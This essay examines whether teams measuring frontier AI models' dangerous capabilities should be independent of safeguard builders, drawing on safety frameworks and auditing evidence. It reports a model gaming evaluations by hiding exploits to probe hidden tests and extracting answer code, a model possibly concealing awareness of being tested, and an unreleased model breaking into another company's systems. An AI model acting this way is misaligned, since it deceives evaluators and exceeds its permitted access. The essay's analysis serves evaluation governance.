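# Should those who measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities be independent of those who build its safeguards?

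## Measuring the hazard, building the safeguard, accepting the risk

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run dangerous capability evaluations on new models. These test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual worries are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. When the results are worrying, the company puts safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, limiting access, or protecting the model's files from theft.

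Many developers describe this work in a published policy called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies cover safeguards for released models, and nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

Managing the risk from a model's dangerous capabilities involves three jobs. The first is to measure the hazard, meaning what the model could do without safeguards, either in the wrong hands or on its own. The second is to build the safeguards and show that they work. The third is to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A measurement team does the first job and a safeguards team does the second, though companies have their own names for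 these teams and sometimes the same people do both jobs.

### One model, two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, describes the steps in enough detail to follow a hypothetical model, Heron, through them. Heron's developer wants to sell access to it, and early users inside the company have noticed that it is very good at laboratory biology.

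Before anyone tests Heron, someone has to write a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with it and by what steps. OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole engineering process through connected equipment with no human involved. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

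Heron's measurement team starts with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The team runs the tests on a variant of Heron that almost never refuses, with the best settings and tools available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. OpenAI treats any single round as a lower bound on that ability, since someone may later find a better technique. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which might involve biologists probing the model by hand, a laboratory study or an outside evaluator.

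The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The company used to call this document the Preparedness Scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes a "holistic judgment" that considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. Suppose Heron scores 68, above the warning level of 60, and the biologists who follow up agree that a novice would get further with it. The group then rates it High.

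The safeguards team is already at work by then, because OpenAI starts building protections once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Its plans go into a Safeguards Report, for which OpenAI lists four contents:

- the ways severe harm could come about in this particular release, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it
- details of how effective those safeguards are
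- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

For Heron, one entry might cover a user who tricks the model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and the evidence might be how much effort hired attackers needed to do the same. Another might cover a banned user who opens a new account.

The advisory group then weighs the two reports together. It considers the level of capability, the harms in the threat model, the strength of the safeguards, and how much risk comparable models from other companies already pose. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

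Version 2 changed how OpenAI tests safeguards, which bears directly on the division of labour. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". A protected Heron scores badly because it refuses most of the test questions, but that score is little guide to what happens once an attacker gets past the refusals. OpenAI now tests each safeguard directly. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical outside review, found the new version clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the company needs.

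Anthropic used the same pair of reports before OpenAI, which acknowledges the parallel in a footnote. Anthropic already had an internal Capability Report in October 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect two weeks before OpenAI's describes both reports, and it requires Anthropic to argue a case in them more than OpenAI does in its own. In the Capability Report, Anthropic makes an affirmative case that the model is still far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In the Safeguards Report, it argues that the protections meet the required standard. Both reports also include recommendations on deployment, so under that policy whoever wrote up the measurements also advised on the release.

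Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, now provides for a Risk Report that considers capabilities, threat models and safeguards together to reach one overall level of risk. This may well be a better way to think about risk, since the parts depend on each other, but it makes it harder for a reader to find the hazard estimate as it stood before anyone considered safeguards. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. At the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working out what safety documentation should come before each major training run.

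Meanwhile, OpenAI applied the version 2 thresholds to a real model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some internal work before the finding was final. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a single post published on 1 September, concluded both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

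The two kinds of finding in the September post are very different. On the hazard side, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On the safeguard side, it refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person could be very good at producing one of these results and have little idea how to produce the other.

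The hazard estimate comes first, which gives the people who make it a lot of influence. If Heron's scores had stayed below their warning levels, the advisory group could have recommended no further action without ever considering whether Heron's biological safeguards were adequate. A low estimate can also lead a company to leave an existing protection switched off. In the summer of 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because they had underestimated what it could do. Nothing in that account suggests that a conflict of interest caused the underestimate, so the case is evidence only of how much depends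 on the estimate.

Some rough arithmetic shows this dependence. Suppose that, without safeguards, 10 in every million Heron users would get seriously dangerous help from it, and that the safeguards stop 95% of them. The residual figure is 0.5 per million. If the true starting number is 50, the residual is 2.5, five times as much, even though the safeguards perform as their builders said. No company's assessment is this tidy, but an error in the first number still carries through to the last, and testing the safeguards harder will not necessarily expose it.

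### Three questions about independence

OpenAI's framework does not specify which team writes either of Heron's two reports, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. A company could follow the framework by assigning the reports to two departments that barely speak, or by assigning both to the same five people.

Functional separation means keeping two tasks and their documents distinct, even if one team does both. This has some value by itself, because a reader of the Capabilities Report can see what the testers found before anyone subtracted the effect of the protections, and a later investigator can tell which of the two estimates was wrong. Organisational separation goes further and gives the tasks to units with different managers, budgets or employers. OpenAI's two reports amount to functional separation. OpenAI's framework does use the phrase "separation of duties", but in the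 appendix on security, where it applies to who gets access to systems and data.

The Safeguards Report includes an assessment of residual risk, so a safeguards team that writes its own report is the first to judge whether its work is good enough. The advisory group then makes a separate assessment, but it starts from a report that already contains the team's judgment.

People often complain that AI companies mark their own homework, and the complaint can mean at least three things:

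1. Is the measurement team independent of the safeguards team? The fear is that people who have to build the protection will also say how much protection the model needs.
2. Are both teams independent of the people who train and sell the model? Here the worry is commercial pressure, or plain attachment to something one has spent a year making.
3. Is either team independent of the person who decides on release? An assessor may hesitate to bring bad news to a boss who has already announced a launch date.

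A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose Heron's developer keeps measurement and safeguards in separate departments, but both department heads answer to the executive in charge of product launches. A rival has a single safety team that does both jobs, and its head answers to the board. The developer's two teams are independent of each other but not of sales, while the rival's team is independent only of sales. It is far from clear which company's hazard estimate deserves more trust, and anyone who looked only at how each company organises the two safety functions would probably prefer one for the wrong reason.

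The subject from here on is the measurement team's independence from the safeguards team. Its independence from the product side and from the decision-maker still matters, because it affects how much that separation helps. Moving the measurement team from the safeguards department to the product department would replace one pressure with another, arguably worse one. Commercial pressure can also reach the measurement team through the safeguards team. If the sales side sets a launch date, the safeguards team has to be ready in time, and a hazard estimate just under the threshold would free it from that deadline.

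The deciding role can also overlap with the other two. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw how the company carried out the policy, including whether it had enough resources, and decided with the chief executive whether the argument in each report was sufficient.

### Degrees of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how independent the people who measure the hazard are from those who build the safeguards than whether they are separate. The table runs from no independence to the most a company can arrange. For each step, it gives the answers one would normally expect to four practical questions about how the measurers relate to the builders.

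| Who measures the hazard | Who appoints them | Who pays | What data they see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who builds the safeguards | The safeguards manager | The safeguards budget | Everything | The company |
| A colleague on the same team | The safeguards manager | The safeguards budget | Nearly everything | The company |
| Another team under the same manager | The shared manager | The shared manager, who divides one budget | Most of it, through daily contact | The company |
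| A team under another executive | That executive | A separate budget, set by the chief executive | What the two departments agree to share | The company |
| A unit that reports to the board | The board or one of its committees | A budget the board approves | Whatever its mandate entitles it to | The board or the company |
| An outside body | Its own leadership, though the developer often picks the body | The developer, a government or donors | What a contract or law provides | The body, within the terms of its contract |

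In practice, the four answers do not always improve together. Anthropic picks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but it notes that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in overseeing the company, has had the power to approve the choice. This gives the trust less control than if it chose the reviewers itself. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for both resourcing the framework and deciding on releases, so a measurement team in its own department could still depend for staff and computing time on the person waiting for its result.

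People who work further from the testing team often see less of the data. The testers' close colleagues can open the raw transcripts, while most of the company may see only a summary. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave ordinary staff redacted summaries of the reports and gave a smaller group a version with few redactions, partly so that this group could point out technical problems. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Even an otherwise independent reviewer who works from a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

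OpenAI promises to publish its evaluation results and reasoning for major deployments, but keeps the right to redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Outside testing is largely at the company's discretion. OpenAI commits to it where it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and a third party is available. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says only that the company "may" seek outside experts.

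The bottom row of the table is therefore not automatically the best. If a developer chooses an outside body, pays it, shows it selected results for a week and can veto what it publishes, that body may be in a weaker position than an internal team with its own executive and full access to the model. A team can also be separate from one group but closely tied to another. If Heron's measurement team reported to the chief scientist, it would be well separated from a safeguards team in the policy department, but it would share a boss with the researchers who trained the model.

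## How doing both jobs can bend the measurement

A team's interests can affect a measurement only if the team has some choice in how to make it, which is why few people worry about who reads a thermometer. Dangerous capability evaluations involve many choices, most of which look like ordinary technical work, so a team's interests can change the result a lot without anyone falsifying anything.

### Where the discretion lies

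The team measuring Heron, the hypothetical model that is very good at laboratory biology, begins by choosing a threat model. If they picture a novice who lacks instructions, they will test whether Heron gives correct instructions. If they picture a novice who has instructions but keeps failing at the bench, they will test whether Heron can diagnose what went wrong. Heron might have one of these skills and lack the other. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that any list of threat models will probably miss some risks, because models learn from different material than people do and may be capable of harmful things that no evaluator thought to check.

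Next the team decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart give an old but clear example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. A project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would have reported that the model was nearly harmless. Evaluators also have no principled way to tell when elicitation has gone as far as it can, so a team's claim to have tried hard is always partly a matter of opinion.

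A company can limit how much its testers' choices affect the results it reports. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how scores change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. A single score would have depended on which effort setting the testers picked.

Analysing the scores also involves choices. METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how much METR's own decisions matter, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard estimate was just under 12 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a cautious evaluator might leave them out in case the model saw them in training, although Anthropic told METR that it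 had not trained on them. Leaving them out cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The choice of curve to fit to the results changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. METR also altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

METR had no reason to prefer any of these answers, and it found that the estimates from reasonable choices generally stay within its very wide confidence intervals. But a team that did prefer one would have many reasonable ways to move its estimate toward it. Three defensible choices that each lower an estimate by 20% will together cut it almost in half.

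Setting the threshold also requires judgment. A safety framework describes it in words, and someone has to decide which score corresponds to those words, as someone chose 60 for Heron's warning level. The words also need interpreting. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in the summer of 2026, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. That seems a fair reading of the definitions, but it depends on how much human help the model is allowed and how hardened the target has to be.

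Finally, someone has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose Heron's score varies by chance from run to run, with an average of 57 and a standard deviation of 3. A single run has about a 16% chance of reaching the warning level of 60, but the best of five runs has a 58% chance. A team that hopes for a low score can run the test once and write up the result, while a team that hopes for a high one can keep running it. The first team could argue that picking the best of several runs rewards luck, and the second could argue that every test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

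More testing would not completely settle the matter, either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. If evaluators can never be certain, they stop testing for some other reason, often a launch date.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, the treatment of odd results made a measurement almost useless. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release, under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any public model tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that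 would grade it. On another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer.

METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and it published what each decision would mean:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
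| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given; far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each row has something in its favour. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which favours counting the attempt as a failure. But breaking into a grading system takes skill, and someone worried about cyberattacks might consider the break-in the most interesting result. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

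METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to the automated monitors METR uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Under the standard method, each cheat the monitors miss counts as a success and raises the estimate, so the monitors' sensitivity is another setting that affects the result. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

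METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In July, OpenAI placed Sol below even the lower threshold, High.

METR does not build OpenAI's safeguards, and nothing suggests that it favored a high or low number. But the case shows how much discretion an evaluator has. Someone who preferred a low number could have reported only 11.3 hours and cited the standard method without breaking any rules. The best protection against this was that METR published all three numbers.

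Even the cheating was open to interpretation. METR took some comfort from it, because OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour and so would probably catch worse. METR added that a much better behaved model might worry it more, since that model could have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a similar ambiguity in a finding by another tester, Apollo Research, that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may rarely notice tests, or it may notice them and not say so. These arguments may all be correct, but together they allow a motivated reader to find reassurance in almost any rate of bad behaviour.

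### Which way a safeguards team might lean

People who complain about conflicts of interest usually expect the team to understate the hazard, with good reason. If Heron is rated High, a team that does both jobs gets months of extra work, often against a launch deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off prematurely to meet deployment dates. Narrowing the scope changes the threat model, and signing off early cuts testing short, so this pressure affects two of the choices described above.

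The same team can also gain from a frightening result. Its budget and influence depend on having a danger to guard against, and a department head who wants ten more engineers will find a High rating useful. Overstating the danger does harm, because filters block legitimate biologists and security researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-5.6 safeguards can get in the way of benign users. People may also stop listening to a safety team that raises too many false alarms.

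A third possibility is that the team defines the hazard as whatever its tools can block. Suppose Heron's safeguards team has an excellent filter for questions that name a dangerous pathogen. When the same people write the threat model, an attacker who names the pathogen comes naturally to mind, and one who describes a laboratory problem without naming anything does not. The estimate that results is neither too high nor too low in any simple sense. It is accurate about one part of the danger and silent about another. This may be the hardest of the distortions to notice, because the hazard report and the safeguards report will agree beautifully. (A team can also tune its safeguards to tests it already knows, but that comes from sharing the questions more than from sharing the job.)

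The team may also grade its own product leniently. Builders know which attacks they designed for and are likely to think of those first when they test. They also choose which figures to report. OpenAI's system card states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in units of one type of chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Both figures are useful, but neither gives the share of harmful requests that still gets through, which a residual risk estimate needs.

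It is difficult to show that a particular weakness in a company's assessment came from a motive, because an honest team working with immature methods would also leave gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims by deception. Although the reviewers expect outside review in general to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, they attributed the important gaps they found to the state of the field and did not single out the company.

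Readers can't correct for the bias in a team's estimates when the team has several motives that pull in different directions and change with the budget cycle and the launch calendar. If the estimates always came out 20% low, a reader who knew that could adjust for it.

### An illustration: the cut-off that moves

This example uses invented numbers to show how a change in incentives can alter a finding even when the test stays the same.

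Suppose a test scores a group of models, half of them safe and half dangerous. The safe models' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the dangerous models' scores are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Because the two distributions overlap, any cut-off will produce some mistakes. A tester who minds a missed danger as much as a false alarm puts the cut-off halfway between the means, at 0.75. This misses 23% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 23% of the safe ones.

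Now give the test to people who will have to build the safeguards. A false alarm costs them weeks of unnecessary work, while a miss may never come back to them. Say a false alarm costs them three times as much as a miss. It then pays them to flag a model only if it is at least three times as likely to be dangerous as safe. At a score of x, the ratio of those two likelihoods is e^(1.5x − 1.125). Setting the ratio equal to 3 and solving for x gives the cut-off that suits them best:

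x = 0.75 + ln(3)/1.5 = 1.48

The conflicted tester's cut-off misses 49% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 7% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, 50 of them dangerous, the conflicted tester lets about 25 dangerous ones through, compared with about 11 for the even-handed tester. Both testers use the same questions and see the same scores. A model that scores 1.2 has about a 66% chance of being dangerous in either case, but the even-handed tester flags it and the conflicted tester passes it.

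The cut-off can also shift the other way. If the team minds a miss three times as much as a false alarm, perhaps because its budget grows with each finding, its best cut-off falls to 0.02. It then misses 7% of dangerous models and flags 49% of safe ones. For harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, the public might prefer that cut-off to the even-handed one, which gives both errors equal weight. There is no reason to think that equal weights are right for a possible catastrophe. The problem is that the conflicted team's own interests decide the weights.

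The shift is ln(3) divided by the distance between the two means, so a better test makes it smaller. With a sharper test that puts the means 3 apart, the same incentive raises the miss rate only from 7% to 13%. With a weak test that puts them 0.75 apart, it raises the rate from 35% to 86%. Better tests therefore partly substitute for independence, which matters most where tests are poor. Judging by the spread of METR's figures for Sol, some current tests are quite poor.

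Real teams don't calculate a cut-off to suit themselves, and companies can fix it in advance, as OpenAI does for its automated tests. This helps, but testers still decide how to elicit the model's capabilities, how to treat odd results and when to stop. Any of these choices can move a model's score across a fixed cut-off.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives matter in practice comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there required certain plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The going rate was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit at most of the plants, so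 some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy, as measured by those repeat readings.

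Near the end of the trial, the researchers also took repeat readings at a sample of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

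The reforms cut that false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once and reported differently depending on which applied, so the improvement did not come from bringing in more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But auditors working under the reforms still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

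The trial introduced all four reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, repeat readings alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would help auditors win work.

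People with the same skills and instruments report different numbers when someone changes whom they depend on, and that general lesson applies well to two teams in an AI company. The details of the Gujarat case apply less well, because the auditors there were outside firms competing for customers, and many of them apparently made numbers up. A salaried measurement team has no customers to lose and would be very unlikely to invent a test score. Its position resembles the auditors' only to the extent that its manager, budget or workload depends on its results.

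The repeat readings are the part that a company could copy most easily, and they do not require a reorganisation. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests without notice. In Gujarat, however, a repeat reading came close to the true level because a chimney emits a measurable amount of dust. When two teams disagree about Heron, there may be no third test to settle the matter. Bunching just under the limit would also be hard to detect, since a company produces a handful of major models a year and not thousands of readings.

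### Bias without dishonesty

The Gujarat auditors probably knew what they were doing. Most people who worry about AI evaluations have a subtler problem in mind, in which a conscientious researcher sincerely reaches the convenient conclusion. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes three experiments that looked for this effect.

In the first study, 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms in the United States read five difficult cases and decided whether each company's accounts followed the rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference was modest, but the prompt was weak, since nobody's job depended on the answer. The auditors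 also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. The auditors also gave their own valuations, which differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each side. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's true value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, although both had read the same information and the bonus rewarded accuracy.

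When the researchers asked the agents how far their role had influenced their estimates, sellers' agents acknowledged about $0.9 million and buyers' agents about $0.1 million, together roughly $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly by whether their reward was a fixed sum, a share of the result or the hope of future business.

A third experiment varied how well the agents knew the person they worked for. Some never met, some sat side by side without chatting, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The gap between the two sides appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and how well they knew each other had no significant effect on it. 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and 25% were right.

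Telling a team at an AI company to be objective, or threatening it with penalties, may not do much, because its members already believe they are being objective. Protecting the measurers' bonuses probably wouldn't solve the problem either, since the pay schemes made so little difference. People were swayed instead by whose side they were on, which favours giving the measurement to people whose role does not include the safeguards. But a team whose whole purpose is to find danger also has a side, and by the same logic it may come to see danger where there is little.

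There are reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI companies. The participants in the second and third experiments were mostly in their twenties and held their roles only for the session. Buyer and seller are also opponents, whereas the measurers and builders in an AI company nominally want the same thing. A professional who has spent years learning to distrust test scores might resist the effect better, or might show it anyway, with more confidence. In the first experiment, neither age nor years of auditing experience affected the results.

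### Drug trials and a rating agency

There is much more evidence from medicine. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low. The data on harmful side effects were too limited to show a difference either way.

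By the standard checks for bias, the company-funded studies looked no worse than the others, and they did somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment). A reviewer using a checklist of good practice might have found little wrong with them, even though their conclusions matched their own results less often than the other studies' did. A Capabilities Report could likewise have sound statistics and careful documentation and still be biased by which question the team asked or how it summarized the answer.

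This evidence is less direct than the Gujarat trial. Nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random, and companies may fund trials they already expect to succeed. The sponsor also profits from selling the product, so its incentive is closer to an AI company's commercial interest in a release than to a safeguards team's interest in its own workload.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to the case of two teams inside one firm, because it compares two divisions of a single rating agency. CDOs, or collateralised debt obligations, are bundles of debt that banks divide up and sell to investors, and they were central to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The agency's ratings division dealt with the banks, helped to bring in business and gave each CDO its first rating. A surveillance division then monitored the CDO. Both divisions used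 the same mathematical model, but each made its own assumptions about the quality of the debts and how likely they were to default together.

The sample was 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance division rated the underlying debts at least one step worse than the ratings division did in 37% of cases, and at least one step better in only 10%. On average, it also assumed that defaults would cluster about 15% more. Its figures were the better guide, since the CDOs on which the ratings division had been most optimistic about clustering were more likely to be downgraded later. Griffin and Tang found that the gap did not come from changes in the debts, the delay between reports or the market's decline in 2007.

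This is an observational study, so some other difference between the divisions could be responsible. Superior resources in the surveillance division are an unlikely explanation, because the ratings analysts were commonly thought to have higher pay and a larger staff. The ratings division's conflict of interest came from sales, not from building safeguards, so the study bears most directly on independence from the commercial side. Even so, it shows two groups of professionals at the same agency, using the same model, reaching systematically different answers in the direction of their interests. It also shows that separation was not enough. By the surveillance division's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one slice that no longer deserved its top rating, and the agency seems to have ignored the warning.

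### The missing experiment

No one appears to have run a comparable test on AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) still lists the effect of conflicts of interest and organisational conditions on evaluators' judgments among the subjects that need research. The case for separating measurement from safeguards therefore rests on analogy and on the great deal of discretion evaluators have. The analogies come from different fields and methods but support the same conclusion, so it would be surprising if AI evaluators were immune. No one knows how large the effect is, or whether a safeguards team would more often understate or overstate dangerous capabilities.

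A company could test for this bias fairly easily. It would give several small groups of its staff the raw transcripts from one evaluation, including the model's attempts to cheat. It would truthfully tell half the groups that they would have to build any safeguards the result called for, and the rest that another department would. Each group would decide what to count, what to discard and whether the model had crossed the threshold. Even a fairly small bias should show in data like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, where defensible estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

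## What other fields learned from separating assessment from control

Regulators of chemicals and food have argued for half a century about whether the people who estimate a danger should work apart from the people who control it. Their experience is the closest precedent for AI companies, because a chemicals regulator has the same three jobs: estimating how harmful a substance is, designing limits or bans, and deciding how much of the remaining risk to accept. Accountants, banks and engineers have separated other pairs of jobs, often to protect a judgement from commercial pressure, and their results apply less directly.

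### The Red Book

During the 1970s, American agencies fought bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics suspected that officials first decided whether to regulate a chemical and then interpreted the science to support their decision. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a central panel of scientists to assess hazards instead, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 638, would have made such a panel's findings binding on the agencies. Congress asked for a study of the idea, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book.

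The Red Book defines risk assessment as using the evidence to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management means weighing the possible responses and choosing one, taking account of engineering, cost and politics. In an AI company, the measurement team would do most of the risk assessment, while risk management would cover both building the safeguards and deciding on release. The precedent is therefore relevant to the measurers' independence from both the safeguards team and whoever decides on release.

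The Red Book draws the line between assessment and control in a slightly different place from OpenAI. It has assessors estimate how much exposure people will have "before or after application of regulatory controls", so estimating the residual risk is part of their job. OpenAI puts that estimate in the Safeguards Report, alongside the description of the safeguards.

The Red Book committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, which amounts to functional separation. It declined to recommend any particular organisational arrangement, and it opposed moving assessment to an institution outside the agencies.

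A comparison of US agencies in the National Academies' chapter on organisation showed no structure that stood out as producing better or more honest risk assessments. At the workplace safety regulator, one directorate had both assessed risks and drafted the early options for controlling them since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration's food bureau had separate offices for the two tasks. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some assessors worked under a different assistant administrator from the regulators they served, and in a few cases an outside body did the assessment.

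That is weaker evidence against separation than it may sound. The committee had few data and no accepted standard for a good assessment, and it said it relied heavily on its members' experience. The agencies also differed in their laws, staff and history, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect. They were public bodies with nothing to sell, so we can learn little from comparing them about pressure from a company's product side.

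Its arguments about the costs of separation have aged better:

- Assessors need to know which controls are under consideration, because each one implies a different level of exposure to calculate.
- Decision-makers need to talk to the assessors to learn how shaky an estimate is and which assumptions drive it.
- An outside body has its own agenda and timetable, so its reports may arrive late or answer a slightly different question.
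- An agency that stops doing assessments may lose the scientists who can understand them.

The committee saw communication and timing problems when assessors and regulators worked in different organisations. It had not observed the loss of expertise, but treated it as a possibility.

Its most interesting objection was that separation would not achieve its main purpose of keeping policy out of the science. Suppose a chemical causes liver tumours in mice at high doses. Someone has to decide whether those tumours count as evidence about people, and which curve to use to estimate the risk from trace amounts in drinking water. The data don't settle either question, and a cautious person will choose differently from a relaxed one. A separate institute would have to make the same policy choices, and its staff would be less accountable for them.

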